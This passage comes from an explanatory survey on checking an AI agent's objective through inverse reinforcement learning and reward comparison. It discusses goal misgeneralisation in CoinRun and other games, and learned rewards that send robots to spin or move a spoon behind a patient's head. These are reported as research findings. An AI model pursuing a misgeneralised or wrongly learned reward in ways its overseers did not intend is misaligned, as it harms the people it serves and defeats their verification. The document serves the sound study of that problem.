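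Two later papers improve on EPIC. Redistribution over successor states also leaves behaviour unchanged under fixed dynamics, but EPIC treats it as a real difference. In *STARC* (2023), Skalse, Motwani and colleagues define distances that ignore it and prove that these distances give both upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret. Under their definition of regret, EPIC gives neither. In 49,152 comparisons in small random environments, the correlation with regret was 0.856 for a STARC distance and 0.778 for EPIC. But STARC distances depend on the dynamics, so a verifier needs access to the new environment. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) addresses a different weakness. EPIC's averages include steps unlike any in the learned reward's training data, where the learned reward may be inaccurate.

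These distances can show whether a reward is acceptable only if there is a trusted reward to compare it with. Newer work such as *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) still starts from two given rewards. When there is no trusted reward, Gleave and colleagues suggest looking for clusters of similar rewards, since a result that several methods agree on is more likely to be correct. But methods that learn from the same demonstrations can make the same mistake, and Jenner and Gleave point out that EPIC cannot show whether any reward in a cluster is right.

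Developers usually know the reward they trained an agent on, and a large distance between that reward and the inferred one would be a useful warning. A small distance is weaker evidence. In the red-door mazes, for example, the distance depends on whether the observer happened to infer "reach doors" or "reach red things".

### A short test for linear rewards

*Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) presents a short set of questions that any agent can take, like a driving test. The paper's exact results assume that the agent acts optimally and that its reward is a weighted sum of features that the tester also uses.

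Suppose a delivery robot crosses a garden. Its reward is w₁ for each paved square on its route and w₂ for each square of flower bed. The owner's own weights are −1 and −10, so the owner wants short routes that avoid the flowers. To keep the arithmetic simple, there is no discounting. At one point the robot can either cross 6 paved squares or take a short cut over 2 paved squares and 1 square of flowers. The owner prefers the longer route, which scores −6 against −12. The robot will agree if

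6w₁ > 2w₁ + w₂, which simplifies to 4w₁ − w₂ > 0.

The two weights are the coordinates of a point on a plane. The line 4w₁ = w₂ divides the plane into two *half-spaces*, and the robot agrees with the owner about that choice if its point is in the correct one. Each further choice in the garden adds another line. For example, choosing 3 paved squares over 5 requires w₁ < 0. The robots that agree with the owner about every choice are those whose weights lie in the intersection of all the correct half-spaces.

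Most of the inequalities are redundant. If the robot also has to prefer 4 paved squares to a short cut over 2 paved squares and 1 of flowers, then 2w₁ − w₂ must be positive, but this already follows from the other two conditions. With two features, the weights that satisfy every inequality form a wedge with at most two edges, so two inequalities are enough for a garden of any size. With more features, more inequalities may be needed, and linear programming, a standard optimisation method, finds which ones.

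A robot with weights −1 and −5 passes this test because it makes the same choices as the owner, even though its weights differ. A robot with weights −1 and −3 fails because it would cut across the flowers. The inequalities have to be strict to exclude a robot with weights of 0, which would rate all routes equally.

The strength of the guarantee depends on what the tester can find out about the agent:

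| Access | Test | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| reward weights | check the inequalities | exact |
| rewards for chosen states | solve for the weights, using at most one state per feature | exact |
| values of states and actions | calculate the rewards, then solve for the weights | exact |
| preferences between runs | ask questions that imply the inequalities | exact |
| actions only | compare actions with the best ones in selected states | none |

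Observing an agent's actions gives no exact guarantee, because an agent that picks a good action once may pick a bad one the next time it is in that state. Still, in simulated grids, the best of three methods for selecting states came close to perfect accuracy.

Brown and colleagues also tested the approach in a driving simulator, where they inferred the tester's values from preferences. When the preferences came from a known reward, the best tests were always right, and one needed only six questions. In a small pilot with preferences from real people, accuracy was 72 per cent.

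They also prove that two questions are enough to verify an agent in every environment with the same states and reward, whatever the actions and dynamics. For each question, the tester builds any environment it likes and sees the agent's entire optimal policy there. Amin and Singh's method for recovering a reward needs more environments as the required accuracy rises. Under these ideal conditions, checking an objective takes less work than recovering it, so a verifier could skip the recovery.

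These guarantees apply to the weights the agent acts on. A verifier who infers the weights from behaviour would have to show that every candidate set of weights passes the test. For an agent that always acts optimally, the candidates include weights of 0, which fail, so the verifier needs some other reason to exclude them. As with PARED's eight features, the test also can't reveal that the agent cares about something missing from the list.

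### Tests that ask for an explanation

Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein examine the reasons for a reward in *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (2023). In their example, a self-driving car learns from recordings in which dogs always cross the road with a person. A reward for stopping for people with dogs and a reward for stopping for people or dogs fit these recordings equally well, but only the second would make the car stop for a dog crossing alone.

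The tester picks a recorded situation, such as a person crossing with a dog, and gets an explanation that gives its reward and how much each feature contributes. If the dog contributes almost nothing, the tester can see that the car may not stop for a lone dog, even though no recording contains one. The tester can then choose between explanations from other candidate rewards, and the method discards the candidates that conflict with these choices.

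A single correct explanation is enough to identify a linear reward if it gives the gradient (how much the reward changes as each feature changes), because the gradient is the list of weights. The saliency maps in this study gave the size of each feature's contribution but not its sign, so with ten features, up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 rewards could produce the same explanation.

This loss of information had serious effects in a simulation of the dog example, where the best possible average return was −2.0. Learning from ranked recordings alone gave −4.2, and adding feedback on gradients improved this to almost exactly −2.0. Adding feedback on saliency maps instead lowered the return to −15.6, because that feedback showed that dogs mattered but not whether they raised or lowered the reward. For linear rewards, collecting more than 128 recordings did not improve accuracy further, because the extra recordings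 came from the same situations.

The method works best when the tester can recognise a correct explanation. This is reasonable to expect for a feature such as "dog", but much harder for the brightness of a single pixel. If the reward is a neural network, its gradient may also change from one state to the next, so an explanation that is correct in one state may not be correct in another.

### When checking the reward is less work

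Checking the reward saves the most work when it has a few named features and the agent will meet many different environments. A person has to read a tree with 20 leaves only once, but has to repeat behavioural tests whenever the environment changes. For an agent that stays in one familiar environment, recovering the reward may take more work than the tests it replaces. GRACE needed thousands of calls to a language model for each robot, and on these tasks it also trained new agents while recovering the reward.

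A neural reward may be no easier to inspect than the agent's policy. When Sapora and colleagues compared GRACE with an older method in BabyAI, the older method's reward and the agent's policy both started from the same network of about half a billion weights, so reading the reward would have meant reading just as many weights. The reward's individual outputs are still easier to judge than the agent's actions, because an output of 1 in a grid without a goal is an obvious mistake, while a move to the left in the same grid could have many explanations. But shaping can make a harmless reward look wrong on a single step, so even an apparently obvious mistake needs further checking.

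Verifiers can require a readable reward, but it may leave out part of what the agent pursues, as "reach the goal" did for the language model that picked up keys it did not need. To look for such omissions, they can also fit a neural reward to the same behaviour. If the neural reward predicts new choices clearly better than the readable one, the reward that people checked is probably missing something.

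## Why a reward that fits demonstrations can fail in new situations

The fourth premise is that the recovered objective still holds in new situations. It can fail because the agent learned an objective its developers did not intend, or because the observer inferred an objective the agent does not have. Both failures can occur together in the video game CoinRun if developers train an agent to collect a coin that always lies at the right-hand end of the level. The agent may learn to seek the coin or to go right, and someone who watches it in those levels may infer either objective.

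| Agent pursues | Observer infers | Result once the coin can be anywhere |
|---|---|---|
| the coin | the coin | observer rightly approves the agent |
| the coin | the right-hand end | observer rejects a sound agent |
| the right-hand end | the right-hand end | observer rightly rejects the agent |
| the right-hand end | the coin | observer approves an agent that will miss the coin |

The mistake in the last row is the most dangerous. It is easy to make because an observer usually knows what the developers wanted, tries a reward that matches it first, and finds that this reward fits every run.

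Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trace both failures to the same kind of ambiguity. When two objectives earn the same reward in every training level, as in the red-door mazes, neither training nor an observer who watches only those levels can distinguish them. An observer who infers the wrong objective needs more evidence about the agent, but an agent that has learned the wrong one has to be trained differently.

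### Steps that never happened in the demonstrations

Suppose the door between a corridor and a storeroom is locked in every demonstration. An agent that pushes the door stays in the corridor and earns 0. The reward function must also assign a value to pushing the door and ending up in the storeroom, but this never happens in the demonstrations, so +100 and −100 fit them equally well. If someone unlocks the door, an agent with the +100 reward will walk in, and an agent with the −100 reward will stay out.

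Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this in their Theorem 4.2. Suppose the dynamics change after the demonstrations. For any choice of numbers, one for each action whose outcome probabilities have changed, some reward function fits the old behaviour exactly as well as the true reward and gives those numbers as the actions' average rewards under the new dynamics. The result holds for all data that depend on the reward only through action values, including optimal, Boltzmann and causal-entropy behaviour.

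Redistribution over successor states makes the theorem apply even when the probabilities change only slightly. On the slippery floor in room B, for example, going forward reaches C half the time, and any rewards x for reaching C and y for slipping fit the old behaviour if they add up to 1. Now suppose that someone treats the floor and the agent slips 49 per cent of the time instead of 50. To make the average reward 100 under the new dynamics, we need

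x + y = 1 and 0.51x + 0.49y = 100.

The solution is x = 4,975.5 and y = −4,974.5. Two such equations have a solution whenever the old and new probabilities differ, and the same reasoning works for actions with more than two outcomes.

These rewards are absurdly large, so a partial remedy is to limit their size. If the observer has reason to believe that every reward lies between −10 and 10, the new average must lie between 0.31 and 0.69. The true average is 0.51, so the error is modest. The limit therefore protects against small changes in the probabilities, but it helps much less in the case of the locked door, because the reward for entering the storeroom can still be anything from −10 to 10.

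The theorem also assumes that the reward can depend on the state an agent ends up in. If the reward depends only on the current state and action, it can't be redistributed and the proof fails. Even then, the rewards for actions inside the storeroom are undetermined, because nobody has seen the agent act there. Skalse and colleagues say that when the agent can reach very different states in the new environment, the inferred reward depends mostly on the learning algorithm's built-in tendencies. An algorithm biased towards sparse rewards would give the storeroom a reward of 0, and a neural network might give it the reward of whichever room looks most similar, but neither value would be evidence about the agent.

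The direct remedy is to unlock the door and watch what the agent does, which is a case of observing it in several environments. This requires the observer to think of testing the door. The test may also be unwise, for example if it could let the agent disable a safety system. The observer then has to rely on a simulation that the agent treats like the real thing.

### CoinRun and goal misgeneralisation

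The demonstrations in CoinRun leave out a combination of features, rather than a step as in the locked-door example. In this two-dimensional platformer, the agent starts on the left and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points and ends the level. Nothing else earns points. A program generates the levels, so the agent can't succeed by memorising a few of them. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin always lay next to the wall at the right-hand end, then tested them on levels where it could lie anywhere accessible.

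The agents still avoided obstacles and reached the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that the agent remains competent in new situations but pursues an unintended objective. They distinguish it from a failure of capability, in which the agent gets stuck or dies. A competent agent with the wrong objective can use its skills to bring about much worse outcomes than the accidents an incompetent agent causes.

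To make this distinction precise, they ask whether a run is more probable if the agent is heading for some goal or if it is following a rule with no goal. They tested the definition in a small grid. For an agent that reliably went to the goal's former location, the calculation gave a probability of more than 99.9 per cent that it was pursuing a goal. For an agent that had memorised one route and moved at random elsewhere, the probability was about 7 per cent. The calculation requires a list of every possible goal, which is feasible for the squares of a grid but quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

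The share of coins an agent collects can mislead us about its objective. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a similar agent on 100,000 levels of *CoinRun* and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. It collected the coin in 59.13 per cent of the test levels, but a simple program that only moved right, sometimes jumping, collected it in 55.50 per cent, because the coin often lay in its way. The trained agent was also better at avoiding monsters and getting past obstacles, which could easily account for the 3.63-point difference. In one level, it jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely while the coin lay in view behind it.

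These runs fit the objective "go right", but the agent might instead be heading for the wall at the end, since the coin always lay beside it. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it went through and kept going right.

The same test shows that trying to read an objective from inside an agent can mislead. These agents consisted of an actor, which chose the moves, and a critic, which estimated how much reward would follow from each state and guided the actor's training. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent was touching the wall and fell once it had passed through. The developers intended the agent to seek the coin, but in 950 images from different stages of the levels, the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to the estimates. An investigator who took the critic's estimates for the agent's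 objective would have wrongly predicted that the agent would stop at the wall, when in fact the actor went right.

Langosco and colleagues found similar behaviour in three other games:

- In a maze where the cheese had always been in the top right corner, the agent went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere.
- An agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89 per cent of the time.
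- An agent earned reward for opening chests, which required keys. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When there were twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

In the last game, collecting keys was an imperfect substitute for opening chests even in training. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents tend to learn substitutes that are easier to recognise than the intended objective or that give more frequent feedback. An agent picks up a key before it can open a chest, so keys are an earlier sign of progress.

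These results do not establish that the agents represented their objectives internally, a question Langosco and colleagues say they do not address. The behavioural objective they describe is closer to the as-if objective that IRL recovers. An agent might also have the coin as its objective but fail to recognise it in an unfamiliar place. An observer who doesn't know what the agent believes may therefore mistake a wrong belief for a wrong objective.

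### More varied training, and training on the worst case

The simplest remedy is to break the correlation in training. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced how often agents missed it, and that more randomisation helped more. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which the coin lay anywhere in the rightmost 20 per cent of each training level. The agent then found coins anywhere in the level, including places where it had never seen one.

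A small amount of variety is not always enough. In the cheese maze, Langosco and colleagues enlarged the region in which the cheese could appear, up to a size of 16. Agents did better as the region grew, but they kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large, even though going to the corner no longer always earned the reward. Developers also have to know which features to vary. The levels of CoinRun already differed in layout, obstacles and monsters, but the coin was always at the right-hand end.

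Training by *minimax regret* makes better use of rare informative levels. Suppose the coin lies away from the right-hand end in one training level in 1,000, and collecting it is worth 1. An agent that always goes right misses this coin and earns 0.999 on average, compared with 1 for an agent that seeks the coin. Ordinary training maximises the average and may stop before closing this small gap. Minimax regret training instead minimises the agent's largest regret on any level, where regret is the shortfall from the best possible policy. The agent that always goes right has a regret of 1 on the rare level, so training must correct its behaviour there to reduce the maximum.

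Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) that approximately maximising average reward permits goal misgeneralisation, whereas approximately minimising the worst expected regret does not. In their grid-world experiments, methods that seek out high-regret levels were more robust than standard training, though they did not always find the minimax regret policy. The approach still needs a level generator that can produce some levels where the two objectives conflict, because if the coin is on the right in every possible level, going right always has zero regret.

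Another approach is to find the candidate objectives and ask a person to choose. Armstrong and colleagues did this with ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation). It compared the rewarded and unrewarded images from training with images from 50 new levels, for which it received no rewards, and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A person could look at a typical high-scoring image for each and pick the intended one. After further training on the chosen reward, the agent collected the coin in 71.70 per cent of new levels. An agent that pursued the average of both candidates, without asking a person to choose, collected it in 65.42 per cent.

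Both figures are clearly above the 55.50 per cent scored by the program that only moved right, but even the better agent missed more than a quarter of the coins. ACE is proprietary, so outsiders cannot easily repeat the experiment, and two of the researchers worked for the company Aligned AI. The idea is still useful to a verifier, who also has to list the objectives that fit and find a situation in which they differ. One answer from a person was enough here because the algorithm had reduced the possible objectives to two.

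### Accurate learned rewards that produce bad behaviour

In CoinRun, the agent learned the wrong objective from a correct training reward. Correlated features can also make a learned reward itself wrong. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studied this in three simulated robot tasks: reaching a target, feeding a person with a spoon and scratching an itch on a person's arm.

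The researchers wrote a true reward for each task, generated runs of varying quality by adding noise to an expert's actions, and used the true reward to decide which of two runs was better. They fitted a neural network reward to 52,326 such comparisons per task, tested it on held-out comparisons, and used it to train new agents.

| Task | Accuracy on unseen comparisons | Success when trained on the learned reward | Success when trained on the true reward |
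|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In nearly all the feeding robot's runs, the spoon approached the person's mouth from the front. The correct reward increases as the distance between spoon and mouth decreases, but the learned reward used the signed difference instead, which becomes negative once the spoon has passed the mouth. The two measures are equal in front of the mouth. Both are 10 when the spoon is 10 centimetres in front, and both are 0 at the mouth. When the spoon is 10 centimetres behind the mouth, the distance is 10 again but the signed difference is −10, so the learned reward was higher there than at the mouth. The robot therefore moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

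Agents trained on the learned reward for feeding optimised it well, so poor training does not explain these failures. They scored an average of 277 on it, while agents trained on the true reward averaged only 124, even though those agents almost always succeeded at the task. The learned reward therefore ranked the worse behaviour higher.

Irrelevant inputs also worsened performance. In the reaching task, the true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the effort of moving, but the network also received the angles and speeds of the joints. It learned to reward spinning, so the robot folded its arm and spun. When Tien and colleagues removed the irrelevant inputs, performance improved drastically. Across their experiments, a reward's accuracy on unseen comparisons poorly predicted how well an agent trained on it would perform, and some rewards with more than 99 per cent accuracy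 produced agents that performed badly.

A verifier who tests an inferred reward on held-back demonstrations can miss failures that appear only in new situations. The held-back demonstrations come from the same situations as the others, so they contain the same correlations. High accuracy on them is evidence that the reward describes familiar behaviour, but the feeding reward that favours the back of the head would be just as accurate.

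Tien and colleagues stress the importance of wider data coverage and of asking further questions during learning. Once an agent has moved the spoon behind someone's head, comparing that run with a successful feeding gives the learner the information it lacked. Refitting PARED's classifier to the language model's latest answers worked similarly. To check a finished agent, a verifier can train a second agent on the inferred reward, look for strange behaviour in that second agent, and then put the original in a situation where it could do the same thing.

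### Rewards that hold for several groups of demonstrators

A learner can use differences between demonstrators to decide which features matter. In *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024) assume that all demonstrators perform the same task near-optimally but with personal preferences. A feature that belongs to the task should then explain the behaviour of every group of demonstrators equally well, unlike a feature that reflects only one group's preferences.

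One method keeps each group's recordings separate instead of pooling them. For each group, it measures how much better the reward would fit if it were rescaled for that group alone. A reward that relies on one group's habits would need a different scale for each group, so the method penalises that improvement when fitting the reward.

Three groups of experts crossed a grid from the bottom left corner to the top right, each by a different route, and one route was much more common in the data than the others. Standard methods partly failed to recover a meaningful reward because they overfitted to the recorded paths. With the penalty, the learned reward reflected all three routes, which makes it more useful if one of them is later blocked.

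The researchers also recovered rewards for five simulated robots from ten demonstrations each, altered the physics and trained new agents on the rewards. For a two-legged walker with changed body mass, agents trained on a reward without a penalty earned an average of about −3, while those trained on the invariant reward earned 4,163. Agents trained with a more common penalty, which only discourages sharp changes in the reward, earned 3,388. For a one-legged hopper, the common penalty did slightly better than the invariant reward, with 3,383 against 3,335. Much of the improvement may therefore come from smoother rewards in general.

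The strength of the penalty has to suit each environment, and Ovinnikov and colleagues say the method's main limitation is that there is no automatic way to set it. They chose the strength separately for each robot and reported the best settings. A verifier does not have the true reward needed to tell which setting is best.

The method also can't remove a correlation that all the demonstrators share. If every group plays levels with the coin on the right, going right explains every group's behaviour equally well. And a verifier usually wants to know the objective of one particular agent. Several agents with the same training could serve as the groups, but they may have learned different objectives, and the method would then describe only what those objectives have in common.

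### Two experts who are almost optimal under the wrong reward

Cao and colleagues showed that an observer with complete knowledge of an agent's policy in two sufficiently different environments can determine the agent's reward up to a constant. Real observers have a finite number of recordings, so they can establish only that the behaviour is close to optimal under an inferred reward. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows that this can fall far short of ensuring that the inferred reward works in new environments.

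The example has two actions and two states, which we can think of as a warm room and a cold room. The experts earn 1 for every step in the warm room and 0 for every step in the cold one. They use a discount factor of 0.9 and receive a bonus for keeping their actions unpredictable.

In one environment, the next room is cold with probability 0.75 whichever action the expert takes, so the expert chooses at random. In the other, the next room is cold with probability 0.25, except that one of the actions in the cold room raises this probability by a small amount β. The expert therefore has only a slight reason to prefer the other action there.

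Suppose an observer infers the opposite of the true reward, −1 for every step in the warm room. In the first environment, choosing at random is also optimal under this reward, so the reward fits the expert there perfectly. The expert in the other environment is nearly optimal under it too, and falls short by less as β shrinks. Yet for any β above 0, these environments pass the standard mathematical test for whether two environments are enough.

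With β = 0.01, the true expert avoids the riskier action in the cold room about 50.2 per cent of the time, and an agent with the opposite reward avoids it about 49.8 per cent of the time. An observer would need more than 100,000 recorded choices to tell the two apart with 95 per cent confidence.

The mistake matters in a new environment where actions have real effects. In the cold room, the agent can now choose to stay or to move to the warm room, which it can never leave. A policy trained on the inferred reward moves to the warm room on only about 4 per cent of its steps in the cold one, whereas the best policy does so on about 79 per cent. The trained policy falls short by about 4.81 under the experts' true reward, including the bonus for unpredictability. The best possible return is about 16.2, so the loss is roughly 30 per cent. (The paper's formula for this environment seems to contain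 a misprint. These figures assume that the agent cannot leave the warm room, which reproduces the published 4.81.)

The 30 per cent figure understates the failure because half of the runs start in the warm room, where the policy can do no harm. In runs that start in the cold room, the policy loses about 9.6 out of 15.5, or 62 per cent.

To find out when a reward does transfer, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour look at the changes to a reward that each environment hides. These are the potential-shaping changes, which form a set of directions in the space of all reward functions. If two environments hide nearly the same directions, an error along one of those directions is almost invisible in both. An angle θ measures how far the two sets differ, ignoring the constant shift that every environment hides. The condition is

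shortfall in any new environment ≤ experts' shortfall under the inferred reward / (k × sin²(θ/2)),

where k is a constant that depends on the problem. The observer therefore needs experts who are very close to optimal under the inferred reward, environments with a large angle between them, or preferably both. At an angle of 1 degree, the guarantee is about 6,600 times weaker than at 90 degrees. With only one expert, a reward can still transfer approximately to environments that are close enough to the original one.

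A test of the condition used a grid where wind sometimes pushes the agent one square further. One expert faced a north wind and the other an east wind. Stronger wind increased the angle between the two environments, and the inferred reward transferred better to a south wind and to a windless grid where each control had a new function.

The guarantee is only a worst-case limit, and k can be extremely small. In the example with the two rooms, the limit is more than 10¹⁴ times the experts' shortfall even at the best angle, so the number itself has no practical use. A verifier can still use the guarantee to choose tests, in which the agent's actions should have large effects that differ substantially between environments. Many recordings from environments that hide the same directions will add little.

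### Small average errors and large regret

Even a reward that is almost exactly right on average can lead to very bad behaviour once an agent optimises it. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, call this an *error-regret mismatch*. They prove that a low enough average error guarantees low regret even in the worst case, but also that for any fixed level of error, some realistic data distributions allow a reward to meet that level and still produce a policy with high regret.

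A learned reward can have a tiny average error on recorded behaviour and still train a robot to behave as badly as possible. Suppose that at every step a robot can either work, which earns 1, or spin on the spot, which earns 0, and that it spins in one out of 10,000 recorded steps. A learned reward correctly gives 1 for working but wrongly gives 2 for spinning. Its average error over the recorded steps is only 2/10,000 = 0.0002, but a robot trained on it will spin forever. With a discount of 0.9, the robot's true return is 0 instead of 10, which is the largest regret possible.

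The average hides the mistake because it weights each step by its frequency in the data. A policy that optimises the reward takes the steps with the highest reward as often as it can, however rare they are in the data, including steps where the reward is high only by mistake.

A stricter limit on the average error would have prevented this. If a step makes up a fraction p of the data, the error on that step can be at most the average error divided by p. An average error below 0.0001 would therefore keep the error on spinning, and so its learned reward, below 1. Working would remain the better choice, provided its own learned reward is accurate. More generally, if every step's learned reward is within δ of the true reward, every policy's return is within δ/(1 − γ) of its true return, and the regret of the policy that looks best is at most 2δ/(1 − γ). So a small enough average error guarantees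 low regret, as long as every step has some chance of appearing in the data.

But the limit on average error has to become stricter as the rarest step becomes rarer. If the robot spins in one out of a million recorded steps, an average error of 0.0001 allows an error of 100 on spinning, so no fixed limit is safe for all data. In a large environment, many possible steps are very rare or missing from the data, and a developer may be unable to train a reward accurately enough to cover them.

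Developers who use RLHF often penalise a model for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour, which discourages steps it rarely took before. Fluri and colleagues show that similar problems persist despite such penalties. In the robot example, a penalty might outweigh an extra reward of 1 for spinning but not an extra reward of 100.

These worst-case theorems establish that a harmful reward can pass the test, but not how often a learning algorithm will find one. The spinning and feeding robots of Tien and colleagues are evidence that learning algorithms do find such rewards in practice.

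A verifier faces the same problem even without training a new agent. To predict behaviour in a new environment from an inferred reward, the verifier has to work out the best policy for that reward, and that policy will tend to include steps whose inferred reward is mistakenly high. If the inferred reward for spinning is too high, the verifier will predict that an agent will spin when it would actually keep working. If the inferred reward is too low, the error may go unnoticed, and the verifier will approve an agent that would spin in the new environment.

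### Rewards that cannot train a fresh agent

Researchers often learn a reward and train an agent at the same time, then judge the reward by how well that agent performs. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2022), McKinney, Duan and colleagues show that a reward learned alongside a successful agent can still fail to train a new one from scratch, which they call a relearning failure. This happened both in small environments with a table of states and in simulated control tasks, and its severity depended on the reward model's design and the runs in its data.

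A likely reason is that the original agent and the reward develop together. Early on, the reward has to distinguish clumsy attempts from slightly better ones. Later, the agent no longer makes clumsy attempts, and the reward may become less accurate on them as it adapts to more skilful behaviour. A new agent starts with clumsy attempts but has only the final reward to learn from.

The original agent's success is therefore weak evidence that the reward describes its objective. McKinney and colleagues recommend training a new agent on the learned reward as a standard test. This helps a verifier because the new agent explores states that the original one has learned to avoid, and may reveal errors in the reward there. A reward that passes may still be wrong. For example, retraining in CoinRun levels with the coin at the right-hand end would not show whether the reward is for getting the coin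 or for reaching that end.

### Caution where nobody has tested the reward

The remedies so far are meant to make the inferred reward more accurate. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), by Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, instead makes an agent cautious where the reward may be wrong. The agent treats the reward its designer wrote as evidence about what the designer wants, not as a definition of it.

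In the main example in *Inverse Reward Design*, a designer writes a reward for a robot that has to reach a target over grass and dirt. The designer doesn't think about lava and tests the reward only in places without it. When the robot later encounters lava, the written reward may include no penalty for crossing it. A robot that takes that reward literally will then drive across the lava whenever that is the shortest way.

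The method assumes that the designer chose a reward that works well in the places they had in mind:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true return, in those places, of the behaviour that the written reward produces)

The robot uses this to work out which true rewards are plausible. The written reward produced good behaviour on grass and dirt, so true rewards that would make that behaviour bad become improbable. But those places had no lava, so true rewards that penalise lava heavily, ignore it or favour it all explain the designer's choice equally well. The robot keeps all of them and picks a route that does well even under the least favourable one. Suppose that crossing the lava gains 4 points by shortening the trip, but that lava might carry a penalty of 100. At worst, crossing scores 96 points less than the detour, so the robot goes round.

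The same rule handles the locked door. When the door opens, +100 and −100 are both still plausible rewards for entering the storeroom. Going in could yield −100 and staying out yields 0, so a cautious agent stays in the corridor. If the true reward is +100, the agent misses it. In an environment where almost everything is new, an agent that follows this rule strictly may find no acceptable action. The rule also depends on which rewards the agent considers. If they all give lava the same value as ordinary ground, for instance because the agent's sensors do not distinguish the two, they do not disagree about lava, and the rule gives the agent no reason to avoid it.

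Engineers can build this kind of caution into a new agent, but a verifier can't add it to an agent that has already been trained. The verifier can still limit where the agent operates. For example, since the plausible rewards differ on the storeroom, the verifier can keep it locked until there is evidence from a test.

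## What a known objective does and does not predict

The fifth premise is that an observer who has inferred exactly the right objective can predict from it alone what the agent will do. The passenger on the way to the airport predicts correctly, but only by also assuming that the driver knows where the airport is and can get there.

The correct objective supplies an agent's wants but not its beliefs. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) says that using the intentional stance means working out both, and that this leads to a definite prediction in many cases but not all.

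### Beliefs, competence and means

Suppose three agents stand in room B, and each is rewarded for entering C. An optimal agent with correct beliefs goes forward. An agent that has seen a wrong map goes back, because it believes that C lies behind it. The Boltzmann agent with β = 5 knows where C is but still goes back about one time in five. An observer who knows only an agent's objective can't tell which of the three it is.

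An agent with correct beliefs and great skill can also be hard to predict. The simple aim of chess is to attack the opponent's king so that it cannot escape, but knowing this aim is not enough to tell which of White's 20 possible first moves is best.

The rules of chess limit how a player can win, but in other settings a short objective can lead to actions that nobody considered when approving it. Suppose one wall in the 10-by-10 grid is a glass partition that the agent can break. The reward is still 1 for entering the goal's square and 0 otherwise. If the route round the glass takes 12 steps and the route through it takes 4, then with a discount of 0.9 the return is about 0.31 for going round and 0.73 for going through, so the agent breaks the glass. A verifier could read that reward without foreseeing this. A planning program would find the shorter route only if its map showed that the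 glass could break.

### Two world models with the same objective

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) of Google DeepMind study how far an observer can predict what an agent will do without knowing its beliefs. Their main results assume that the observer knows the agent's objective and has unlimited data, and that the agent always takes the decision it expects to be best.

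A *world model* describes the agent's beliefs as a set of causal rules that determine each variable from other variables and hidden factors. It gives the probability of each outcome and what would happen if someone fixed a variable from outside. The agent doesn't have to contain these rules, as long as it behaves as if it used them. An agent is *grounded* in an environment if its beliefs about the effects of every decision there are correct.

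In one example, a medical AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1, and its objective is for the treatment to work for as many patients as possible. Blood pressure, which is at level 0 or level 1, also affects the result. The AI is grounded, so its beliefs match the records of both treatments. It now has to treat patients who also take a second drug, which holds their blood pressure at level 1.

The table shows two world models that the AI might have. Both explain the records using five equally common patient types that nobody can observe directly. Each pair of results lists treatment 0 first, then treatment 1.

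| Patient type | Usual blood pressure | Usual results | With the second drug, model A | With the second drug, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | fails, works | fails, works | fails, works |
| 2 | 0 | fails, works | fails, fails | works, fails |
| 3 | 0 | works, fails | fails, works | works, fails |
| 4 | 1 | works, works | works, works | works, works |
| 5 | 0 | fails, fails | fails, works | works, fails |
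| Share of successes | | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.4 |

Without the second drug, models A and B make the same predictions, and treatment 1 is better on average. With the drug, two AIs with the same objective prescribe different treatments if one has model A and the other has model B. The AI with model A expects treatment 1 to work for 80% of patients and treatment 0 for 20%, so it prescribes treatment 1. The AI with model B expects treatment 1 to work for 40% and treatment 0 for 80%, so it prescribes treatment 0.

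The models agree about patients of types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was already at level 1. They differ about types 2, 3 and 5 because the records contain no patients of those types at that level. More records from the same population would not help. A clinical trial of the two drugs together would show which treatment the AI ought to prescribe, but not which one it believes to be better, since it learned from the earlier patients.

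### Bounds on the preference gap

The *preference gap* is the success rate the AI expects from one treatment minus the rate it expects from the other. The observer can rule out treatment 0 if the gap in favour of treatment 1 is positive under every world model that fits the records.

The lowest possible gap is −0.4, as in model B. Among the 40 per cent of patients already at level 1, treatment 1 works for both types and treatment 0 for only one, which gives treatment 1 a known lead of 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. In the worst case for treatment 1, it fails for all of the other 60 per cent and treatment 0 works for all of them, so the gap is 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4.

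In the best case for treatment 1, those 60 per cent respond the other way round, and the gap is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. The AI's true preference could therefore lie anywhere from 0.4 in favour of treatment 0 to 0.8 in favour of treatment 1. The records narrow the range, which would otherwise run from −1 to 1, but the AI could still prefer either treatment.

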